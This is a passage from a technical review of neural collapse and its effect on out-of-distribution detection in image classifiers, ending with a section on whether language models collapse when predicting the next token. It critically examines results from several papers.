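These are apparently single runs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. NC1 also measures only part of neural collapse. All the networks were trained with AdamW, which, according to Zhao and colleagues, tightens clusters without producing the full symmetric arrangement. Collapse may still help detection up to some point, but a lower NC1 does not reliably indicate that one training recipe will detect outliers better than another.

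### How good the detection is

Even the best network's detection error is high, at 65%, and the improvement looks large partly because the ordinary networks did so poorly. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%, so the energy score barely beat chance on the ordinary VGG17 (94.92%) and did worse than chance on the ordinary ResNet-18 (97.40%). Harun and colleagues tested no other detector, so a better post-hoc score might have achieved much of the improvement without any change in training.

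Some of the remaining errors may not be real errors, because some test sets contain objects from the training classes. ImageNet-100 and the pets dataset both include boxers and Chihuahuas. ImageNet-100 also includes many other dogs and birds, and STL-10, another of the eight test sets, has a class for each. Detection error was 99.04% on aircraft, and one of the training classes is "wing". Overlap can't explain all the errors, though, since detection error was still 67.69% on NINCO, which its creators checked for objects from ImageNet's classes.

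### Outliers made from ID features

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to missing outliers by making its own. It begins with ordinary training until collapse appears, which takes about 70 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100. It then mixes pairs of ID features from different classes:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = \lambda h_i + (1 - \lambda) h_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The mixtures lie between classes, where near-OOD inputs plausibly land as well.

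Under full collapse, a mixture is always closer to the global mean than the features that produced it. If every centred class mean has length $m$, the centred mixture satisfies

$$\|h_{\text{mix}} - \mu_G\|_2^2 = m^2\left[1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\frac{C}{C-1}\right].$$

In the three-class example, mixing $(8, 0, 0)$ and $(-4, 6.93, 0)$ equally gives $(2, 3.46, 0)$, which has length 4 instead of 8. With 100 classes, an equal mixture of two such vectors has about 70% of the original length.

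BootOOD is designed to strengthen this difference. It tracks the typical distance of ID features from their centre and defines several smaller target distances, four by default for CIFAR-100. A small auxiliary network, the radius head, learns to assign each mixture to one of these targets, and a second loss penalises the gap between the mixture's distance and its target. The classifier's weights receive no gradient from the OOD losses, and the radius head is not used at test time.

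### Shorter features instead of orthogonal ones

The separation loss would push the feature of an unfamiliar truck away from the pickup truck class. A limit on length would let the feature point towards that class as long as it stays shorter than the features of real pickup trucks. In the three-class example, an outlier at $(4, 0, 0)$ meets this limit, although its separation loss is as high as that of a perfect class 1 feature.

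The length requirement is easier to meet than orthogonality because acceptable features can lie anywhere in a ball around the centre, while orthogonal features must lie in directions the classes don't use. A narrow network may have no such directions, but it always has room nearer the centre. However, outliers may end up close to the ID features. If ID lengths vary, as they did in Müller and Hein's SwinV2 network, a long outlier feature can be the same as a short ID feature.

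BootOOD also applies the separation loss to the mixtures, so it does not rely on length alone. On CIFAR-100, removing the two radius losses lowered AUROC by 4.2% and removing the separation loss lowered it by 0.7%, so length seems to matter more. Starting the OOD losses without the initial training phase lowered AUROC by 2.6%.

Another limitation of the radius losses is that they can affect the features of real outliers only indirectly. A mixture combines the features of two ID images and has no image of its own, so the network can shorten it only by shortening those features or turning them further apart. Under full collapse, they are already as far apart as possible, so the network can only shorten them.

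The published algorithm scales each mixture to unit length before computing the radius losses, which would make them insensitive to the length they are meant to control. This is probably a notation error. The algorithm also picks the target distance at random, independently of the mixture, so the radius head can learn nothing from the assignment. On average, the distance loss then pulls every mixture towards the mean of the targets, just as a single target would. But using one target instead of four lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 1.33%, so the code may choose targets differently.

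### Results with and without length

The tests used ResNet-18 networks and three runs per dataset. The table gives AUROC for several post-hoc scores applied after BootOOD training. ImageNet-200 is a subset of 200 ImageNet classes.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature length | 92.40 | 43.09 | 74.75 |
| Entropy | 88.32 | 83.09 | 82.95 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.17 | 82.31 | 84.16 |
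| Energy | 87.65 | 81.98 | 80.79 |

Feature length is the best score on CIFAR-10 but fails on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC is below 50%, meaning that OOD features tend to be longer than ID features. The training aims for the opposite, and a plot in the same paper shows CIFAR-100 features that are longer than OOD features, with only a narrow overlap. The AUROC and the plot can't both be right if they use the same network and the same measure of length.

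The headline results use length, entropy or softmax probability, whichever works best on each dataset. The selection supposedly used only ID validation data, but the paper does not explain how data without outliers could rank the detectors.

On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, BootOOD had an AUROC of 92.40%, compared with 90.70% for nearest neighbours on an ordinary network and 94.14% for outlier exposure. On ImageNet-200, comparing BootOOD and the ordinary network using the same score, maximum softmax probability, isolates the effect of training. BootOOD raised near-OOD AUROC from 83.34% to 84.16% but lowered far-OOD AUROC from 90.13% to 89.32%. Classification accuracy stayed almost the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 and rose from 77.19% to 78.89% on CIFAR-100.

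The apparent advantage over methods based on orthogonality is hard to trust. In this comparison, Wu and colleagues' separation loss method classified only 54.39% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, more than 20 points below the ordinary network, which suggests that the rerun went wrong. NECO's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 47.91%, but Ben Ammar and colleagues had obtained 70.26% with the same type of network and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data.

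Plain normalisation may be a simpler way to make feature length informative on CIFAR-100, since it needs only two extra lines of code and no artificial outliers. After normalised training of a ResNet-50, Haas and colleagues reached an AUROC of 77.1% against CIFAR-10 and 84.2% against Tiny ImageNet with feature length alone, up from 73.2% and 73.4%. The comparison with BootOOD's 43.09% is inexact because the ResNet-50 is a larger network.

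## When tighter collapse makes detection worse

Training teaches a classifier to tell its classes apart and does little to preserve information that doesn't help with that. An outlier may differ from the training data only in information the network has discarded. If tighter collapse means that the network discards more, it could make such outliers harder to detect.

Detectors such as ViM can separate the features $(4, 0, 0)$ and $(4, 0, 5)$ even though they produce the same logits. But once an earlier layer has removed a difference between two inputs, no score computed from the features can recover it.

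### Two inputs with the same feature

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, illustrate the loss with a linear network. Each input has the form $x = y\,a + s$, where $y$ is a class label of 1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is everything unrelated to the label. The network computes a feature $h = Ax$ and a single logit $w \cdot h$, and training minimises

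$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot Ax})\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|w\|_2^2 + \|A\|_F^2\big).$$

The last term is weight decay. If $A$ responds to a direction orthogonal to $a$, that response increases this penalty without helping to predict the label. The best $A$ therefore maps every such direction to zero, so moving an input any distance along one of them doesn't change its feature.

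Suppose the first entry of an input indicates the class and the second measures a colour cast, which is 0 in every training image. A network that computes $h = (2x_1, 0)$ maps both $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 50)$ to the feature $(2, 0)$. A detector that uses only this feature can't distinguish the two inputs, even if the second image is bright green.

However, training features can collapse without this loss. A network that computes $h = (2x_1, x_2)$ produces the same training features, and so the same NC1 measure, but it maps $(1, 50)$ to $(2, 50)$, which is easy to detect. The two networks differ only in how they respond to $x_2$, which never varied in training. Weight decay favours the first network, but this is only a tendency in a deep network that starts from random or pretrained weights.

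Collapse is more informative about properties that vary in training. If the training images had many different colour casts, the second network would spread each class out along the second axis, so it could satisfy NC1 only by learning to ignore the cast.

### Center loss on CIFAR-10

Center loss is a direct way to encourage compact classes. It penalises the squared distance between a feature and a learned centre $c_y$ for its class:

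$$L_{\text{center}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|h - c_y\|_2^2.$$

Rahul Ray tested its effect on detection in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 40 epochs. The detector computes a Mahalanobis distance on normalised features, a cosine similarity and the entropy of the prediction. A small calibration network, trained on CIFAR-10 images, house numbers and random noise, combines these into a score. The table gives AUROC for four versions, each trained once from the same random seed.

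| Version | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With center loss | 91.63 | 89.55 | 99.80 | 93.66 |
| Without center loss | 93.72 | 90.79 | 100.00 | 94.83 |
| With center loss, last stage only | 89.88 | 89.67 | 98.57 | 92.70 |
| With center loss, calibrated on noise only | 92.22 | 89.14 | 99.97 | 93.77 |

Removing center loss raised average AUROC by 1.17 points and lowered classification accuracy from 93.40% to 93.11%. The AUROC gain is not much larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Over five runs with center loss, average AUROC had a mean of 93.37% and a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The single run without center loss scored higher than all five, but this would happen one time in six even if the loss had no effect.

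The CIFAR-100 result is more convincing. The gain was 1.24 points, and the standard deviation between runs was only 0.39. Ray also kept CIFAR-100 out of calibration and used only 50 of its classes, chosen because they don't correspond to anything in CIFAR-10.

House numbers are a less clean test because the calibration network was trained on 5,000 of them, although Ray evaluated on a separate 21,032. That training may not have mattered much, since AUROC on house numbers rose slightly, from 91.63% to 92.22%, when Ray calibrated on noise alone. The paper reports this as a fall to 89.14%, but that is the figure for CIFAR-100.

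Ray suggests that center loss shrinks the space between classes, where outliers would otherwise be easier to detect, and that it makes the covariance matrix unreliable. Ray's experiments test neither idea. The first is hard to reconcile with Ray's measurement of compactness, since center loss raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5. Ray didn't measure collapse in any other way, so we don't know whether the network moved closer to a simplex ETF.

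Information that the last layers discard may survive earlier in the network. Ray's detector therefore combines features from the network's final stage with those from its second stage, which respond more to texture and colour. Using only the final stage lowered AUROC on house numbers by 1.75 points and left CIFAR-100 almost unchanged. The information-loss objection predicts this pattern, because house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in texture and style as well as content. But the standard deviation on house numbers is 1.34 points, so single runs can't establish the pattern.

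### Networks trained on one kind of image

The problem should be worst when all the training images look alike. A network that classifies tissue slides doesn't need to represent what makes an image a tissue slide, because every image is one. Yang and colleagues studied eight single-domain image collections, including satellite images, food photographs and yoga poses. They withheld about a third of the classes in each collection as in-domain outliers, and their out-of-domain outliers included handwritten digits, textures, scenes and chest X-rays.

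Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the outliers. This reverses the definition used so far, but lower is still better.

To measure how many dimensions the features use, they compute the effective rank,

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat{\lambda}_i \log \hat{\lambda}_i\Big),$$

where $\hat{\lambda}_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If $k$ directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is $k$, so full collapse with $C$ balanced classes gives $C - 1$. In a ResNet-50 with 2,048 feature dimensions, the effective rank was within about 15% of the number of classes on six of the eight collections. For six classes of colon tissue it was 5.2.

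The strongest evidence for information loss comes from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels on a very varied collection of images. With its original features, the Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 1.09% on out-of-domain outliers. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to classify the narrow collections, this rose to 22.30%. The architecture, the type of score and the test images were the same, so the fine-tuning must have made the features less useful for detecting these outliers. Fine-tuning did help detect the withheld classes, improving FPR95 from 81.21% to 68.30%.

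Nearly all of the increase in FPR95 occurred on the four collections of ordinary photographs. The rate rose from 0.67% to 37.32% on food, from 1.70% to 47.56% on yoga poses, from 7.20% to 59.78% on rocks and from 0.10% to 29.38% on waste. It stayed below 5% on the other four collections. Yet rocks and waste were the two collections on which the ResNet-50 had collapsed least.

Yang and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds how much the nearest-neighbour score distributions of ID and OOD inputs can differ. If ID and OOD features differ by at most $\varepsilon$ inside the class subspace and have an average squared length of at most $\tau^2$ outside it, the bound is about $\varepsilon + 4\tau^2$. This requires OOD features to have little length outside the subspace, but subspace detectors rely on that length to identify OOD inputs. In 38 of 40 ordinary networks, OOD features had more length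 there than ID features.

The bound is also wrong when $\tau$ is small. If every training feature lies at $(8, 0, 0)$, an outlier at $(8, 0, 0.1)$ is 0.1 away from its nearest neighbour, but the formula allows a difference of only 0.04. The proof supports a bound proportional to $\tau$ instead, so the general conclusion still holds.

### Learning from a teacher with broader features

Yang and colleagues' remedy, teacher-guided training, makes the classifier keep some of the variation that it would otherwise discard. It uses a frozen DINOv2 as the teacher and works as follows:

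1. Compute the teacher's feature $u(x)$ for each training image, along with the teacher's class means and global mean $\mu$.
2. Subtract $\mu$ and remove the part of the feature that lies in the span of the centred class means. What remains is a residual, $u_{\text{dom}}(x)$, that describes differences within classes, such as lighting or the staining of a slide.
3. Attach a small extra network to the classifier's features and train it to predict the direction of this residual, alongside the usual cross-entropy loss.
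4. Discard the teacher and the extra network after training.

The additional loss is one minus the cosine between the predicted and actual residuals. If two slides of the same tissue have different staining, the classifier can lower this loss only by giving them different features, which counteracts NC1.

With the ResNet-50, average FPR95 for nearest neighbours fell from 34.98% to 22.71% on out-of-domain outliers, but only from 70.28% to 68.39% on withheld classes. For the Mahalanobis distance, Yang and colleagues report a fall from 25.55% to 13.94% on out-of-domain outliers. Their results for the individual collections, shown below, average 22.47% before and 15.59% after, so the gain may be closer to 7 points than 12.

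| Training data | Classes | Effective rank, ordinary | Effective rank, guided | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 12.1 | 12.67 | 0.73 |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 18.0 | 6.34 | 2.66 |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 117.1 | 52.22 | 35.16 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 3.65 | 0.90 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 47.0 | 30.17 | 31.69 |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 15.9 | 13.69 | 1.80 |
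| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 64.9 | 14.49 | 17.93 |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 389.3 | 46.54 | 33.87 |

The severity of collapse does not predict which networks fail. The kidney tissue network is severely collapsed but has the lowest FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score, while the rocks network has a very high effective rank and the second highest FPR95. FPR95 with the energy score doesn't follow severity either. It is 79.23% for kidney tissue and 15.78% for clothing. Low classification accuracy may better explain the worst Mahalanobis results, since the food and rocks networks classified only 53% and 67% of known test images correctly.

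Larger gains in effective rank did not reliably bring larger improvements in detection. On yoga poses, the rank grew tenfold but FPR95 got slightly worse. The remedy clearly helps on average, but the experiments can't separate the benefit of using more dimensions from that of imitating a model with much broader training. Where there is enough compute for a second network at test time, DINOv2 could also run beside the classifier to catch out-of-domain images.

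### Simple outliers and the residual subspace

A detector can also fail to use information that the features still contain. Peng and colleagues, in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, argue that this explains why some detectors recognise subtle outliers but miss simple ones such as handwritten digits. Collapse concentrates the variance in a principal subspace, so distances between features depend almost entirely on that subspace. A small but unusual component in the residual subspace hardly changes them.

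Suppose typical ID distances have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the principal subspace, and a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.002 in the residual subspace. An outlier has a principal distance of 1.1 and a residual distance of 0.03. Its combined distance is $\sqrt{1.1^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 1.1004$, so the residual contributes almost nothing, even though the residual distance is ten standard deviations above its mean and the principal distance is only half a standard deviation above its own.

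Their method, D-KNN, therefore scores the two subspaces separately. It scales features to unit length, subtracts the mean training feature and splits the result by PCA. It then adds the mean back to each part, rescales both parts to unit length and finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest training feature in each subspace. It standardises each distance using its mean and standard deviation on ID data and averages the two. In the example, the standardised distances are 0.5 and 10, so the score is 5.25.

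The table gives FPR95, now in the usual sense, for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The average covers seven OOD datasets.

| Detector | MNIST digits | House numbers | Resized LSUN scenes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 0.01 | 87.2 | 79.9 | 50.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 44.3 | 38.2 | 72.1 |
| ViM | 97.0 | 69.8 | 94.5 | 86.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 31.3 | 42.1 | 29.4 | 36.8 |
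| D-KNN | 2.3 | 32.0 | 29.9 | 26.7 |

D-KNN greatly improves on plain nearest neighbours, but the MNIST results don't support the explanation. The energy score detects the digits almost perfectly using only the logits, which the residual subspace barely affects. ViM, which does use a residual, accepts 97% of the digits as in-distribution. The digits must therefore look unusual within the class subspace.

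Feature length may explain the pattern better. If digits on a plain background produce short features, their logits would be small, and the energy score would detect them. The Mahalanobis distance would miss them, as it missed the short features that Müller and Hein studied, and nearest neighbours on normalised features could not use their length, because normalisation removes it. This is a guess, since Peng and colleagues don't report feature lengths.

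D-KNN's advantage also varies between networks. On a DenseNet, it lowered average FPR95 from 23.4% to 17.6%, but raised FPR95 on MNIST from 1.6% to 5.5%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, average FPR95 fell only from 57.1% to 54.6%, because FPR95 fell by 15.6 points on iNaturalist but rose by 9.6 points on ImageNet-O.

Peng and colleagues also applied D-KNN to CIFAR-100 images with added noise to simulate sensor failure. They report that AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 79.7% to 94.9%, but 79.7% is the score for maximum softmax probability. Plain nearest neighbours already reached 93.4%. The noisy images also still show trained classes, so they are not strictly OOD.

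Concentration here is the variance in the principal subspace divided by the variance in the residual subspace. The ratio was 28 for a CIFAR-10 network and 490 for a CIFAR-100 network. The CIFAR-100 ratio can't be for the subspace that D-KNN uses on that dataset, which keeps 95% of the variance and would give a ratio of about 19.

Their theorem assumes that the average ID and OOD scores stay at least $\Delta$ apart while the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ID scores shrinks to zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of ID inputs beyond a threshold halfway across this gap is then at most $4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, which also goes to zero. Tighter collapse would thus reduce false alarms. The information-loss objection applies to the assumed gap, which disappears if the network gives outliers the same features as training images. The theorem also doesn't bound the share of outliers that the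 detector misses.

### Which detectors win on which networks

If collapse makes some signals weaker and others clearer, the best detector should depend on how collapsed a network is. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this with 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They trained VGG-13 networks from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers, with five runs per setting. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

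Their main measure is the area under a risk curve, which rises when a detector accepts OOD inputs before correctly classified ID inputs. They rank the scores within each setting and use statistical tests to group the top score with those that can't be distinguished from it. The table lists the scores that appeared most consistently in these groups.

| Network | Near | Mid | Far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
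| VGG-13 | Energy, maximum logit | CTM, fDBD, energy | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide |
| Fine-tuned ViT | No consistent winner | Kernel PCA reconstruction error | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM is the largest cosine between a feature and any class direction. fDBD measures how far a feature is from the boundaries where the predicted class would change. NNGuide combines energy with similarity to nearby training features. Kernel PCA reconstruction error measures how badly a nonlinear version of PCA reproduces a feature. pNML estimates how easily the last layer could have learned a different label for the input.

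The training method also affected the result, but less than the architecture did. Two of the three methods used for VGG-13 gave the network an additional way to express low confidence, and the third, Deep Gamblers, let it abstain for a fixed reward. With Deep Gamblers, the Mahalanobis distance and the residual were also among the best scores on far outliers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a comparison of 56 ImageNet networks that had the same architecture but different training recipes. No detector was best for every recipe.

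The VGG networks were much more collapsed than the transformers. On a measure of NC3 that is 0 when weight vectors and class means align perfectly and 2 when they are unrelated on average, the VGG networks ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 and the transformers from 0.85 to 1.27. Detection scores based on class directions and boundaries did well on the VGG networks, and those based on reconstruction and residuals did well on the transformers. This fits the idea that residuals are more informative when collapse is weak. But the transformers also had a different architecture and broad pretraining, either of which could explain the difference.

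To separate collapse from architecture, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared networks of the same type and tested whether pairs with similar collapse measurements also had similar detector rankings. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across the three VGG training methods and the ViT. It stayed significant in all four groups after they controlled for ID performance, and in three after they also controlled for the training dataset.

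They then used eight collapse measurements to choose a shortlist of detectors for ResNet-18 networks, after learning the relationship from VGG-13 alone. Compared with always using CTM, the best detector on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best of all 22. Much of this improvement arises because each shortlist had about eight detectors and the evaluation counted only the best. The improvement over random shortlists of the same size was 36% on near and mid outliers and 65% on far ones. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the chosen ones.

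In one of their experiments, discarding information usually improved detection, contrary to the idea that it does harm. They kept only the leading principal components of the VGG features before scoring, which removes the directions in which training features vary least. Detection improved in 50 of 64 comparisons with the Mahalanobis distance, and in 70% to 80% with CTM, fDBD and NNGuide. For these scores, the discarded directions evidently contained more noise than useful signal. The experiment doesn't rule out harm from information that the network loses during training, because that information never reaches the features.

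### Why the results disagree

The choice of score explains part of the disagreement. On one set of CIFAR-100 features, FPR95 for handwritten digits ranged from 0.01% to 100% depending on the detector. A poor result from one score therefore doesn't show that the network has lost the information. The objection is stronger when every score fails, or when the same score works on the features before fine-tuning, as it did with DINOv2.

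The effect also depends on the type of outlier. The DINOv2 comparison shows that learning the classes can improve detection of near-OOD inputs while harming detection of far-OOD ones. The comparison doesn't establish a general rule, since Ray's clearest evidence against center loss came from CIFAR-100, which is closer to CIFAR-10 than house-number images are.

Whether compact classes help detection may depend on how varied the training data is. Supervised contrastive training pulls images of the same class together. In Peng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average FPR95 of nearest-neighbour detection from 30.3% to 10.9%. They describe networks trained this way as often more collapsed than ordinary ones. On Yang and colleagues' narrow datasets, the same kind of training raised out-of-domain FPR95 from 34.98% to 44.39%, but lowered it on withheld classes from 70.28% to 64.68%.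 The variety of the training data is a plausible reason for the difference, but the studies used different networks and settings, and neither tested the effect of variety alone.

Tighter collapse may not harm detection if outliers have a separate region of feature space. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the cluster loss worsened detection on its own but improved it when combined with the separation loss. These results test the explanation, but they come from single runs.

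The benefit of using several layers for detection is less certain. Harun and colleagues improved detection by collapsing a late layer and kept an earlier layer spread out for transfer, but they did not combine the two layers for detection. Ray combined layers but did not test whether the earlier one restored information that collapse had removed.

Collapse also means different things in these studies. Ray encouraged compact classes, Yang and colleagues measured effective rank, and Peng and colleagues measured the concentration of variance. None of these shows whether a network has the full symmetric arrangement.

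Yang and colleagues cite Haas and colleagues as finding that features close to collapse harm detection, while Ray cites the same group as finding that normalisation brings on early collapse and improves detection. The 2022 measurements support Ray's description. The 2023 follow-up, which attributes the equal lengths of ID and OOD features to collapse, is closer to Yang and colleagues' reading.

A direct test would be to train the same network on the same data to several controlled degrees of collapse, with repeated runs, and compare several detection scores on near and far outliers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose such an experiment and leave it to future work.

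## Whether language models collapse when they predict the next token

The classifiers discussed so far sort images into at most 1,000 classes. A language model that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) is also a classifier, and its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Its layers turn the preceding text, called the context, into a feature $h$, and an output matrix with one weight vector per token turns $h$ into logits. The class of a context is the token that actually comes next, so the class mean of "dog" is the average feature of the contexts that "dog" follows.

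Subspace detectors and the separation loss both need ID features to leave part of the feature space empty. Neural collapse would guarantee this in an image classifier with enough dimensions, but it is much less clear whether anything similar happens in a language model.

### Four conditions that fail

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which neural collapse normally appears. Language modelling breaks all of them.

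The classes outnumber the feature dimensions. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, too few for a simplex ETF, which needs at least $C - 1$ dimensions for $C$ vectors. The classes are also very unequal in size. In TinyStories, the collection of machine-written children's stories that Wu and Papyan used, a token has about 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Training also usually stops after at most a few passes through the data, when the model still predicts many tokens wrongly.

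The remaining condition is that similar contexts should have the same label. More than half of the TinyStories sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows only three quarters of the time. Any model that sees only those words is wrong about the next token at least a quarter of the time, and its average loss can't fall below 0.56, the entropy of a 75/25 choice.

This ambiguity is incompatible with exact NC1. A model always gives the same context the same feature. If the features for each next token collapsed to a single point, the feature of "Once upon a time" would be both the mean for the comma and the mean for any other token that follows it. Those tokens would then share a mean, so the model would make the same prediction in every context that any of them follows.

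Long contexts complicate the argument because almost every one is unique and so has only one next token in the training data. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this case by training small transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 sequences contains a unique number, a shade and a variety of shape, and the label is one of eight combinations such as "red circle". After 30 epochs, the features reflected shared attributes, so red circles lay closer to red squares than to blue squares, although nothing in the labels connects red circles with red squares. By 10,000 epochs, this structure had weakened, and the features of the larger models had moved towards the equal spacing of a simplex ETF.

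So a language model might collapse if it could memorise unique contexts over thousands of passes over the training data. Language models are not ordinarily trained this way, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a single pass over fresh text could give a different result.

### More classes than dimensions

*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the softmax code as a replacement for the simplex ETF when $C > d + 1$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $d$ is the number of feature dimensions. A softmax code arranges unit weight vectors so that the shortest distance from any one of them to the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region that contains them) is as large as possible. This arrangement is the simplex ETF when there are enough dimensions, and a regular polygon when there are only two.

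Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues worked out every softmax code for $d + 2$ to $2d$ classes in $d$ dimensions in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026). No two vectors in such a code have a positive cosine. For example, six classes in three dimensions lie at the two ends of each axis, so any two have a cosine of either 0 or −1. The general problem is open for more than $2d$ classes, which includes GPT-2 small, with about 65 tokens per dimension. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) cites a proof that the classes spread uniformly over a sphere as their number grows without limit. This is a plausible guide to what a language model might approach.

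Unlike a simplex, a softmax code can place some classes closer together than others. Jiang and colleagues found that similar classes, such as cats and dogs, often received neighbouring weight vectors, and that forcing a different assignment made the network worse. However, they created the shortage of dimensions artificially, by shrinking a ResNet-18 to ten feature dimensions and training it on CIFAR-100. The network also needed unit-length features and weights and a low softmax temperature, conditions that an ordinary language model may not meet.

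Crowding does not force tokens to overlap much. A standard bound, which Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) use in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, gives the smallest possible value for the largest absolute cosine among $C$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |\hat{w}_i \cdot \hat{w}_j| \geq \sqrt{\frac{C - d}{d\,(C - 1)}}.$$

For GPT-2 small this is only 0.036, so token vectors can be nearly orthogonal even though they can't all be exactly orthogonal. Liu, Liu and Gore found that four families of open language models fit many more vectors than dimensions into their feature space, in line with this geometry.

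### The first broad measurement

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. The models had 30 architectures, with 64 to 1,024 feature dimensions and 1 to 12 layers, and trained for up to ten epochs. TinyStories uses 29,233 distinct tokens, so even the widest model had about 29 classes per dimension.

Since the original properties can't all hold in this setting, Wu and Papyan adapted the measures:

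- For NC1, they compare the spread within two classes with the distance between the class means, and average over all pairs.
- For NC2, they measure how much the lengths and cosines of the centred class means vary. They also measure hyperspherical uniformity, which is how evenly the means spread over a sphere.
- For NC3, they take the cosine between each token's weight vector and its centred class mean. They call it uniform duality when this cosine is similar for all tokens, even if it is low.
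- For NC4, they count how often the model's prediction matches the token with the nearest class mean.

They then tested whether these measures are linked to generalisation, meaning a lower loss on new stories. Most of the measures were linked to it across all the models, but larger size and longer training could improve both the measures and the loss. So they also trained 21 copies of one small model, with two layers and 768 dimensions, that differed only in the order of the training data. The table gives each measure's trend across models and its link with validation loss among the 21 copies.

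| Property | Trend with size and training | $R^2$ with loss at fixed size | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small spread within classes | Improves | 0.19 | 0.0485 |
| Equal lengths | Improves | 0.03 | 0.487 |
| Equal angles | Worsens with size | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Hyperspherical uniformity | Improves | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Weights aligned with means | Improves with training, not size | 0.32 | 0.006 |
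| Uniform duality | Improves with width | 0.00 | 0.978 |
| Agreement with nearest mean | Improves | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

As language models get larger, their class means spread more evenly over the sphere and move away from equal angles, as the theory for many classes suggests. NC3 doesn't develop with size. The optimiser may be the reason, since AdamW is common in language modelling and prevents NC3 in image classifiers, but unequal class sizes and ambiguous contexts could explain the absence of NC3 just as well.

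With seven tests, a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence. Dividing the usual threshold by seven gives 0.007, and only the p-values for hyperspherical uniformity, alignment with the means and agreement with the nearest mean are below that. Among the duality measures, uniform duality is linked to loss across sizes but not at a fixed size, while plain alignment is linked to loss at a fixed size but not across sizes. Wu and Papyan suggest that collapse may itself contribute to generalisation. Their test can't show this, because some orderings of the data might lead to a better-trained model, which would improve both collapse and generalisation. They also caution that the result, from one small architecture trained for one epoch, may not extend to larger models.

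### A measure that depends on scale

The apparent fall in within-class spread has a more specific problem. With $\sigma_c^2$ as the average squared distance between the features of class $c$ and their mean, Wu and Papyan's measure for a pair of classes is

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c - \mu_{c'}\|_2^2} \cdot \frac{1}{\|\mu_c - \mu_{c'}\|_2^2}.$$

The first factor is a standard measure that doesn't change if every feature doubles in length. Wu and Papyan added the second factor to emphasise pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart. Doubling the length of every feature divides this second factor by four. They also found that centred class means grow longer in wider and longer-trained models. The product of the two factors could therefore fall even if the classes overlapped as much as before.

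In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) describes being misled by the same extra factor. An earlier version of the paper reported that spread within groups of tokens fell 145-fold between the smallest and largest models of one family. The largest model has eight times as many feature dimensions as the smallest, which alone accounts for a factor of about 64. The decrease disappeared with the standard measure.

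In Wu and Papyan's most heavily trained model, the measure averaged 0.00018, but a rough calculation suggests that it is this small because of the extra factor. The centred class means had an average length of about 107, so two means at right angles would be about 151 apart, and the factor would divide the measure by nearly 23,000. Without it, the value would be around 4, which means that the average squared spread within a class would be about four times the squared distance between classes. This estimate could be well off, because it multiplies averages and assumes that the lengths are in the same units as the features, but the small number is still not evidence of tight classes.

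The results for hyperspherical uniformity and for agreement with the nearest mean don't have this problem, because rescaling all the features changes neither.

### Why the average cosine is no evidence of a simplex

Abrahao also shows that another common piece of evidence for collapse is empty. Take any $K$ vectors, subtract their mean, and call the results $\tilde{v}_1, \dots, \tilde{v}_K$. They sum to zero, so

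$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k \tilde{v}_k\Big\|_2^2 = \sum_k \|\tilde{v}_k\|_2^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} \tilde{v}_j \cdot \tilde{v}_k.$$

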